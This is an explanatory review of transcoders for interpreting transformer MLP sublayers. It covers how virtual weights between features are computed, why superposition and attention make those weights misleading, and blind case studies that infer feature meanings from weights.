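# Can the weights between transcoder features explain what a transformer's MLP layers compute?

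## Transcoders and the problem of reading an MLP sublayer

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs and to describe them in terms a person can follow. Much of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer alternates between attention sublayers, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayers, which process each position separately. The MLP sublayers have been harder to interpret than the attention sublayers.

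A transcoder is a second network that imitates one MLP sublayer to make it easier to interpret. It has far more units than the sublayer, but only a few are active at once. If the imitation is close and each unit has a recognisable meaning, the fixed weights between units in different layers might describe what the model computes on any text, whereas most other methods describe what it computes on one text at a time. Researchers disagree about how well the weights describe this computation, and the disagreement is largely about how transcoders work and what the usual tests of them measure.

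### The residual stream and the neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every sublayer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back in. Each layer of the model therefore makes two additions:

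x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth the vector is just the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier sublayers have written.

In its simplest form, the MLP sublayer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

Each row of W_in is the direction that one neuron reads, and the matching column of W_out is the direction it writes. Between them sits σ, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without σ the two matrices would collapse into one and there would be little to explain. With it, a neuron contributes only when the input switches it on. (Many current models use a gated version, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input together, but the difficulty is the same.)

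We can't explain an MLP sublayer by writing down what each neuron detects, because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they are active on unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition. When a network has more properties of its input to represent than it has dimensions, it can give each property its own direction and let the directions overlap. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few of the properties are present at once. The shortage of dimensions affects the residual stream as well as the neurons. An MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer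 model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately produced polysemantic neurons. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP sublayer and a gate that lets only eight be active per token. Then they trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sublayers. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron to about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed body-part words after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". The mixing was also visible in the weights, where a dense neuron's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of its corresponding sparse neurons' vectors, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control.

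Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron and four mutually exclusive kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the lowest achievable prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the loss drops to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though the inputs never overlap.

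### Why sparse autoencoders leave the MLP opaque

The first widely used remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes in a vector of activations x from one place in the model and tries to give the same vector back, by way of a wide hidden layer:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training minimises the squared distance between x̂ and x, plus a penalty that pushes most entries of f(x) to zero. Each unit of such a dictionary is usually called a feature, and ideally it is active on one recognisable kind of input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons and found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

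An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model. It gives no account of how the model got there, and this becomes a problem once an MLP sublayer lies between two features of interest. Suppose a feature before the sublayer writes in direction d and a feature after it reads in direction e. With ReLU neurons, the rate at which the first drives the second is

Σ_j (e · w_out,j) × s_j(x) × (w_in,j · d)

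where the sum runs over all neurons j, the vectors w_in,j and w_out,j are what neuron j reads and writes, and s_j(x) is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The first and last factors never change. The middle one flips from input to input. A sum with a handful of large terms would be manageable, but SAE features tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons, so a great many terms matter and a different subset of them is live on every text.

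In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the consequence with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays inactive in some other sentences with Polish surnames. Averaging over many sentences gives a general figure, but that figure no longer explains what happens in any one of them.

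### The transcoder

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE and a different target. Its input x is what goes into the MLP sublayer, and it has to predict what comes out:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ. This constant controls how much accuracy is traded for fewer active features. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, the direction it writes back. The language model stays frozen while the transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

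With SAEs, the nonlinearity sits between the features, spread over thousands of neurons. A transcoder's different training target moves it into the features, each of which has its own ReLU. Once a feature is active, its output reaches later layers only through addition (attention aside), so a single fixed number can describe its direct connection to a later feature.

The penalty in the original loss grows with the size of activations as well as their number, so it also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. Two later designs separate the choice of which features are active from how strongly they activate. TopK keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features and makes λ unnecessary. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, leaving activations above it unchanged and setting those below it to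 zero. The number of active features can then vary from token to token, and the training penalty acts on that number directly. Because the number changes in jumps, training has to use an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

The choice between JumpReLU and TopK matters when reading weights. With JumpReLU, whether a feature is active depends only on its own input. TopK can also turn a feature off because others in the same layer grew stronger, and the weights between features don't capture this competition.

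### Per-layer, skip and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoder described so far is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), which stands in for one MLP sublayer. It has a built-in handicap. With only K features active, the map from small changes of input to changes of output has rank K at most, whereas the corresponding map of a real MLP has relatively high rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a matrix that runs straight from input to output:

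TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

In this skip transcoder, W_skip handles the roughly linear part of the MLP's behaviour and leaves the rest to the features. The drawback is that some of the computation happens outside the features, in an unlabelled dense matrix.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes where features write. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let a feature read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

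a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for large activations. CLTs are meant to reduce duplication, since per-layer transcoders often learn near-copies of one feature in several successive layers, which a CLT can merge. Ameisen and colleagues diagrammed how features influence one another on given prompts and found that the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

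A CLT takes more compute to train than PLTs because each layer needs a decoder for its own MLP output and for that of every later layer. For a 16-layer model, that means 136 decoder matrices instead of 16. A CLT also departs from the original model's structure. The MLP at layer 9 computes its output from the residual stream at layer 9, but a CLT may produce part of that output from a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 3.

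### What the usual scores measure

L0, the average number of features active on a token, measures sparsity. There are several ways to measure accuracy. The fraction of variance unexplained is the transcoder's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average output, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Another measure is how much the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, rises when the transcoder replaces the MLP sublayer. A third is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and altered models, which captures any change in the predictions, whether or not it makes them worse.

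Replacing every MLP sublayer with transcoders at once produces a replacement model. This is a severe test because errors accumulate from layer to layer. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235.

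These measures can disagree. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 4B against a replacement built from the model's own most active neurons and one trained linear map. The neuron-based replacement did better on KL divergence and considerably worse on unexplained variance. Some of what a transcoder learns in order to reduce its squared error evidently makes little difference to the model's predictions.

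All of these scores have a more basic limit because they test only outputs. The loss function compares MLP(x) with TC(x) and does not measure how the original neurons produced MLP(x). Two networks that give the same outputs on the test texts get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make a replacement match the original exactly on a chosen prompt, but they warn that the replacement may still lack mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that it may use different mechanisms from the original. Interpretability ratings do not measure this either, since a feature can be easy to name and still play no part in the original computation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that the field has no agreed measure of quality even for SAEs, which researchers have studied for longer.

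### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

The early question about transcoders was whether, for all their convenience, they were less accurate or harder to interpret than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both on three small models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B). At equal sparsity, inserting a transcoder into the model raised its loss by no more than inserting an SAE did, and the transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, and acknowledged that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with better settings.

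They also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not interpretable. For the SAE features, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. The difference of three interpretable features is well within chance, so the result supports only the claim that the two kinds are about equally interpretable.

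Paulo and colleagues ran a larger comparison the following year. They had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature, then tested the descriptions. In one test, called fuzzing, the model judges whether the tokens highlighted in a passage really activate the feature. The table gives fuzzing accuracy and the percentage rise in the model's loss, where K is the number of active features.

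| Model | K | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip | Loss rise: SAE | Loss rise: transcoder | Loss rise: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
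| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Transcoder features are clearly easier to describe here. The plain transcoder has worse loss than the SAE in both rows that include it, contrary to what Dunefsky and colleagues found on other models. Adding the skip connection makes the transcoder's loss better than the SAE's. The plain transcoder's loss also gets worse when K doubles from 32 to 64. More active features ought to help, so single entries in the table may be somewhat unreliable.

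The gap in interpretability may exist because MLP inputs are easier to describe than MLP outputs, regardless of transcoding. Paulo and colleagues trained their SAEs on outputs, while a transcoder's encoder reads inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues had used an SAE on MLP inputs in their blind rating to remove this difference, and they found transcoder and SAE features almost equally interpretable.

Neither study could check whether the features matched anything in the original model, because nobody knew what the right features were. The sparse children's-story model allows this check, because so few of its neurons are active at a time that an ideal dictionary would recover them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on its layer 2, each with 8,192 features and eight active per token, the same as the MLP. The transcoder's error was 0.010 and the SAE's was 0.038. The researchers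 then found the learned feature closest to each true neuron and compared the two output directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

The transcoder kept its lead even when its architecture did not exactly match its target's. It led in every repeat of the comparison with other values of K and other sparsity rules (0.661 against 0.378 with K at 4, for example). The setting still favours transcoders because its MLP is a sparse sum of separate units, which an ordinary dense MLP may not be.

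Although the transcoder had the right width, sparsity and functional form, and left only 1% of the output unexplained, its features matched the true output directions at just 0.709 on average. Part of the shortfall may come from rarely active neurons, which count as much as any others in the average but barely affect the error. Still, a transcoder can reproduce the output almost perfectly even when its features point in different directions from the model's own units.

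### Open transcoders

Anthropic has kept the transcoders for its own models private, so outside work depends on open releases. The largest suite is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to McDougall and colleagues, each layer has JumpReLU transcoders with about 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target L0 of 10 or 100, each with and without a skip connection. The two smallest models also have CLTs. For a few configurations, the suite includes several training runs from different random starts, so researchers can check whether a feature appears in more than one run.

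Per-layer ReLU transcoders with 163,840 features each are available under a permissive licence for the 4B, 8B and 14B sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses them, and *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools* (2026) uses them along with newly trained transcoders that it releases. Quality varies between suites. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and call the ones for Qwen3 4B weak.

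CLTs have been slower to spread because training them takes so much compute and storage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library that makes this training feasible for a university group. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, using one machine with eight H100 processors. Compression cut the stored activations for that run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report that CLTs trained with the library explain roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs.

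Nearly all published work with these suites traces features on particular prompts. McDougall and colleagues hope their release will help with open problems such as finding circuits from the weights of single-layer transcoders, independently of any input.

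## How a weight between two features is calculated, and what it leaves out

Finding a circuit from the weights alone requires a number for each pair of features that doesn't depend on the input text. Elhage and colleagues introduced the basic idea, which they call virtual weights. Because the residual stream is linear, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer gives the direct connection between them. Dunefsky and colleagues applied this to transcoder features.

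### The derivation

Take a source feature s in one layer, with decoder vector d_s, and a target feature t in a later layer, with encoder vector e_t and bias b_t. At a given token position the target's activation is

z_t = ReLU(e_t · x + b_t)

where x is the residual stream just before the target's MLP sublayer. Suppose the target is active. The ReLU then passes its input through unchanged, and the bias is the same on every text, so the part left to explain is e_t · x.

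Since x is a sum of the token's embedding and the earlier sublayers' outputs, e_t · x splits into a separate contribution from each of them. For the MLP sublayer in the source's layer, with input x′, that contribution is e_t · MLP(x′). Now put the transcoder in place of the MLP:

e_t · MLP(x′) ≈ e_t · TC(x′) = Σ_s z_s(x′) (d_s · e_t) + e_t · b_dec

Each term of the sum belongs to one source feature, which gives the attribution of s to t:

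attribution = z_s(x′) × (d_s · e_t)

The activation z_s depends on the text. The dot product d_s · e_t is the virtual weight, and it stays fixed once the transcoders are trained. If the weight is 0.5, a source activation of 4 adds 2 to the target's input, and an activation of 1 adds 0.5.

The equation is approximate because the transcoder's error also contributes to the target, adding e_t · (MLP(x′) − TC(x′)), which no feature accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues draw this remainder in their diagrams as separate error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs.

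A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has several decoder vectors, one for each layer it writes to. Its virtual weight adds up those the target can read:

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)) · e_t

where ℓ runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's.

### Why the same calculation fails through a real MLP

A standard way to compute attribution, called input-times-gradient, multiplies the source's activation by the derivative of the target with respect to the source. For two SAE features on either side of an MLP sublayer with output y, Dunefsky and colleagues write it as

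z_s × ∂z_t/∂z_s = z_s × (∂z_t/∂y) × (∂y/∂z_s)

While the target is active, ∂z_t/∂y is the target's encoder vector. But ∂y/∂z_s depends on which neurons are on, so the connection's strength and even its sign can change. Suppose the source's signal reaches the target through two neurons, the first with a strength of +2 and the second with a strength of −3. Raising the source by one unit raises the target by 2 when only the first neuron is on, lowers it by 3 when only the second is on, and lowers it by 1 when both are on.

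Input-times-gradient gives exactly the attribution derived above when applied to transcoder features. With a transcoder, the derivative is constant wherever the target feature is active.

### Connections through attention heads

So far the source and the target are at the same token position. Attention heads also carry information from one position to another, and the derivation extends to them. A head's output at position t is

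Σ_u A(t,u) W_OV x_u

Here x_u is the residual stream at position u, A(t,u) is how strongly the head attends from t to u, and W_OV is the head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head copies and in which direction it writes the copy. Taking the dot product with e_t and picking out source feature s at position u gives

attribution = A(t,u) × z_s(u) × (d_s · W_OVᵀ e_t)

The vector W_OVᵀ e_t acts as an encoder vector for the earlier position. It picks out information that would activate the target if the head copied it over. The last factor is again fixed, but it is now multiplied by two factors that change with the text.

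Each head has its own weight for the same pair of features, so a source can excite a target through one head and inhibit it through another. Chains of heads add further weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that computing the weight for every head would be of little use unless we also knew what determines where each head attends.

### De-embeddings

The source in these formulas need not be a feature. Token embeddings are also vectors in the residual stream, and multiplying all of them by a feature's encoder vector gives one score for each token in the vocabulary:

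de-embedding = W_Eᵀ e_t

where the columns of W_E are the token embeddings. The scores show how much each token would contribute directly to the feature, and computing them requires no text at all. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They took this as a sign that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. Since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, the list suggests a somewhat broader category.

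De-embeddings are most informative in the first layer, where only one attention sublayer has acted on the token before it reaches the feature. In later layers, a token can influence a feature through many intermediate steps that the direct score leaves out. Similarly, multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix shows which next tokens the feature directly promotes.

### What the fixed number leaves out

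A virtual weight gives the strength of one route from the source feature to the target feature. Several other things also determine how much the source affects the target on a real text.

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each sublayer, mainly by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this as multiplication by a constant, estimated from the vector's length before and after normalisation. On a single token the constant is the same for every source, so it doesn't change which sources contribute most to a target, but it does affect comparisons between layers. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth in many models, so normalisation shrinks an early feature's contribution more in later layers.

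The size of a weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling a feature's decoder vector and halving its activations leaves the transcoder's output unchanged, but it doubles every virtual weight leading out of that feature. Some training penalties don't fix the scale. For example, the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on each activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector, which stays the same under this rescaling. Attributions also stay the same, because the activation halves when the weight doubles. Ranking raw weights makes sense only if the features share a scale, for instance if every decoder vector has length 1.

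The weights also leave out how attention patterns form. The formula for heads takes A(t,u) as given, so it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph shows connections from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote the word. The graph doesn't show the interesting part of the computation, which is that attention went to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. A feature whose only role is to direct attention could have virtual weights near zero and still be essential.

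A source can also act on a target through other features. Suppose the direct weight is 0.2, but the source also excites a third feature with a weight of 2, and that feature inhibits the target with a weight of −0.3. Whenever the third feature is active, the indirect route contributes −0.6 per unit of the source's activation, and the total effect is −0.4. The total depends on which features are active, so it varies from text to text even though the weights are fixed. With skip transcoders, the source also affects the target through the skip matrices of the layers in between. These effects are linear, but the dot product of the two feature vectors doesn't include them.

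Finally, an attribution measures a change to the target feature's input, not to its activation. Whether the target becomes active depends on its threshold and on everything else that feeds into it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe a case where this makes the largest weights misleading. They trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation, so that its virtual weights are exact products of its matrices, and fitted a transcoder to its MLP. One feature is strongly active only on newline tokens in blocks of repeated declarations in code. But the weight from the newline token to this feature is small, and the largest positive weights come from position embeddings, as if the feature tracked position in the text.

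Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, but with opposite signs, so the two contributions nearly cancel. The input that activates the feature comes from attention to tokens such as "public" and ");" earlier in the code. The weights that explain the feature's behaviour are mostly inhibitory. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of input from attention, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative direct weights to the feature and would need much more input to cross the threshold. In practice, only newlines activate it strongly.

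One way to recover some of the missing factors is to measure them on each text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, adopt a version of the attribution from Ameisen and colleagues:

attribution = z_s × (d_s · J · e_t)

Here J is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream at the target with respect to the residual stream at the source. The calculation fixes attention patterns, normalisation and activation functions at their values on that text. If the residual connection were the only route and there were no normalisation, J would be the identity matrix and the result would be the plain dot product. Including J makes the attribution more accurate on that text, but J changes between texts, so the result is no longer a weight that applies to every text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also find that connections that stand out in the weights alone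 don't always hold across contexts.

### Why compression forces spurious weights

Even with perfect features and no attention or normalisation, many virtual weights would be misleading because the features outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream.

If 4,096 source features connect to 4,096 target features through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, there are about 16.8 million virtual weights between them. The encoder and decoder vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so most of the weights can't vary independently of the others. Similarly, the one-layer transformer of Turner and colleagues has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights.

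Suppose that the ideal circuit connects each source to exactly one target, with a weight of 1 for that pair and 0 for all other pairs. As a matrix, this circuit is the identity, which has rank 4,096. The real weight matrix passes through 256 dimensions, so its rank is at most 256. For any matrix of rank r, the sum of the diagonal entries is at most √r times the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the diagonal entries are all 1, they add up to 4,096, and the squared entries must add up to at least

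4,096² / 256 = 65,536

The real connections account for only 4,096 of this. The other 61,440 has to come from the pairs that should have a weight of zero, so the root-mean-square weight of those pairs is at least 0.06. Training can redistribute these unwanted weights but can't remove them while keeping the real connections at full strength.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the general phenomenon weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When the features on both sides of a connection are in superposition, the weights between them must be too. Finding the right features therefore doesn't remove the unwanted weights between them.

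Unwanted weights that average only 0.06 can still matter, even though a real weight can be 1. Many features presumably draw on more than one source, which would make each real weight smaller, and with millions of pairs the largest unwanted weights are well above average. Suppose that all encoder and decoder vectors have length 1 and that unrelated vectors point in random directions. In 256 dimensions, the dot product of two unrelated vectors then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√256 = 0.0625, barely above the minimum just calculated. Among 4,096 unrelated sources, the largest dot product with a given target will be about 0.23 by chance.

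Suppose the target also has a real connection with a weight of 0.15. This is a plausible strength, since an encoder vector of length 1 that reads 44 perpendicular sources equally has a dot product of about 0.15 with each. But 0.15 is only 2.4 standard deviations above zero, and more than 30 of the 4,096 unrelated sources will exceed it. In a list of the target's strongest inputs, all of these would rank above the real one.

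These dimensions match the model of Turner and colleagues, which has a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has only one layer, so it has no weights from one transcoder feature to another, but its direct weights from input tokens to output tokens go through the same bottleneck. For the input token "IN", the largest of these weights promotes "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training data.

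Treating feature directions as random is a simplification, because training can place related features close together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, their overlaps can reinforce the signal instead of adding noise. A large dot product between two related features may therefore be useful to the model even if it didn't arise from a distinct computational step. The random calculation is best read as an estimate of how large a weight can get by chance.

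### How activations reverse the ranking

A network can tolerate large spurious weights because most of them rarely have any effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through the smallest example, which stores two features in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) is the readout for the first feature, and ReLU(−h) is the readout for the second. The spurious weight from the first feature to the second feature's readout is −1, as large in magnitude as the weight from each feature to its own readout. When only the first feature is present, this weight makes the input to the second ReLU negative, so the ReLU correctly outputs zero. An error occurs only when both features are present, because they cancel and both readouts return zero. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, this happens in one of every 10,000 inputs on average.

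The same reasoning applies to the target with a real connection of 0.15 and a spurious one of 0.23. Suppose that the target becomes active when its total input exceeds 1 and that every text resembles one of the two in the table.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the real source | 8 | 0 |
| Its contribution (weight 0.15) | 1.20 | 0 |
| Activation of the spurious source | 0 | 4 |
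| Its contribution (weight 0.23) | 0 | 0.92 |
| All other inputs | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Total input | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Target | active | inactive |

The spurious source ranks first by weight, but it contributes nothing on text A, the only text where the target is active. The real source contributes 1.20 there, so setting its weight to zero would reduce the total to 0.30 and turn the target off. Removing the spurious weight would leave the target active on text A and inactive on text B.

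The spurious weight is still part of the network. If a text raised the spurious source to 8 and other inputs did not inhibit the target, the total would be 1.84 and the target would activate wrongly. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

Real models also have large weights between features that are rarely or never active together. Ameisen and colleagues describe such weights in language models, and Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, describe them in vision models. An obvious remedy is to combine each weight with a measure of how often its two features are active together. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) does this for components of a model's own weight matrices. It multiplies the average joint activity of two components by the dot product of their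 write and read directions.

However, joint activity is a poor guide to inhibition. A source with a strong negative weight to a target may suppress it so strongly that the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. A filter that discards every pair without joint activity would remove such connections along with the spurious ones.

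### Four questions for the evidence

A claim that a virtual weight explains part of a model's computation rests on the answers to four separate questions.

The weights belong to the transcoder, so they describe the original model only to the extent that the transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found individual cases where the features resemble parts of the original model. In one case, two transcoder features divided up the activity of a single neuron, and combinations of just four neurons' output vectors could approximate the features' decoder vectors. A few cases can't establish how common this resemblance is.

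A weight may have no effect on real data. In the example above, the spurious weight had no effect on whether the target was active. Checking this requires activations from a large body of text, and the result can depend on the text used. A connection that seems unused in English prose might matter in computer code.

A weight can have a real effect and still make the model's predictions worse, as a side effect of fitting many connections into few dimensions. Turner and colleagues test whether a weight helps the model by removing it and measuring the change in loss. Even when a weight clearly helps, this test doesn't settle whether the weight explains what the MLP computes.

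If retraining a transcoder from a different random start or with a different dictionary size changes its features, the weights between them change too. Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy models from different random starts and found that the real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the spurious weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. However, they knew in advance which features the toy models had to represent, whereas a transcoder has to learn its features. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature for saying the word "during", using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word. No single feature was active on all twelve, and the features were more specific in larger transcoders. One weight in a small transcoder may therefore correspond to several weights in a larger one, each leading to a narrower feature.

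## Case studies: identifying features from their weights

If virtual weights describe how a model computes, a researcher should be able to use them to work out what activates a feature before reading any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on features from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11. For each feature, they traced what feeds into it, guessed what kind of text it responds to, and only then looked at the text that activates it.

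### The rules of a blind case study

The usual way to label a feature is to read the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. That would spoil a test of the weights. Someone who already knows that a feature responds to citations will notice the citation-like connections and pass over the rest, and will come away thinking the weights are easier to read than they are. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore set three rules for what they call blind case studies:

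- The researcher never sees the tokens of a prompt and refers to them only by number, such as "example 5701, token 37".
- The researcher may run the model on these hidden prompts and look at which transcoder features are active and how much they contribute to one another, but not at the direct contributions of tokens, which would give the text away.
- Anything that doesn't depend on a prompt is allowed, including virtual weights and de-embeddings (the scores for how much each vocabulary token contributes directly to a feature).

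The blind studies use activations as well as weights. An algorithm starts from a feature's activation on a hidden prompt and works backwards. It computes the attribution of every earlier feature at every token position and keeps the k largest. It then does the same for each of those k features, which gives k² longer paths, and keeps the k strongest. The remaining paths show which features mattered on that prompt, and the researcher uses the fixed weights to work out what those features mean.

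### Feature 355

Dunefsky and colleagues give the most detail about their study of feature 355. They chose it by its position, not because it was easy. It was the 300th feature in the transcoder among those active on more than one token in 10,000, and they had already studied the 100th and 200th without hiding the text.

The case study began with a hidden prompt on which the feature's activation is 11.91 at token 37. The algorithm found contributions from that token and several earlier ones.

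| Token | Contributing feature | What its weights point to |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Layer 0, features 16632 and 9188 | Semicolons |
| 37 | Layer 6, feature 11831 | The same two semicolon features |
| 36 | Layer 0, feature 13196 | Years such as 1973, 1971 and 1967 |
| 35 | Layer 6, feature 21046 | Two layer-0 features for surnames |
| 31 | Layer 0, feature 10109 | An opening parenthesis |

The researchers inferred the meanings of the layer-0 features from their de-embeddings. For the two layer-6 features, they first found the layer-0 features with the largest virtual weights to them. The top two sources for feature 21046 were a feature for endings such as "kowski" and "owicz" and a feature for English surnames such as "Hawkins" and "Robertson", so they concluded that feature 21046 responds to surnames in general.

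An opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggest an academic citation with another to follow, as in "(Smith 1973; Jones 1981)". The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside such citations. A second hidden prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a small contribution from a layer-0 feature whose de-embeddings include "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and the publisher "Springer".

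When they finally looked at the text, they found that the feature's strongest examples were semicolons in academic citations, as they had guessed. Weaker examples included semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, so the guess was too narrow for the weak activations.

This is an impressive result for a method that doesn't involve reading the text, but only the surname clue depended on weights between features in different layers. The semicolon, the year and the parenthesis came from the de-embeddings of layer-0 features that were active on the hidden prompt. A reader given "(", a year and ";" might well have guessed "citation" without the surname. Virtual weights were also used to compute the attributions that picked out the important features, but the activations on a particular text had already filtered those weights.

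### Hiding the first layer

The rules don't prevent someone from guessing a feature's meaning without tracing a circuit. Features in layer 0 often respond to one token or a small family of tokens, so someone could partly reconstruct the prompt from a list of the active ones and their de-embeddings, then guess the meaning as they would from ordinary examples.

Dunefsky and colleagues closed the loophole in what they call restricted blind case studies, where the researcher can't see the activations of layer-0 features on the hidden prompts but can still see those features' weights. To learn that a layer-6 feature responds to surnames, for example, the researcher has to use its weights to layer-0 features, as with feature 21046. A correct guess under these rules is better evidence that the weights show what a feature responds to.

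The paper lists nine case studies, two under the ordinary blind rules and seven under the restricted ones. The researchers count five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. Elsewhere the paper refers to "six of the eight", which would match the list if the eight exclude feature 355, leaving four successes and two partial successes.

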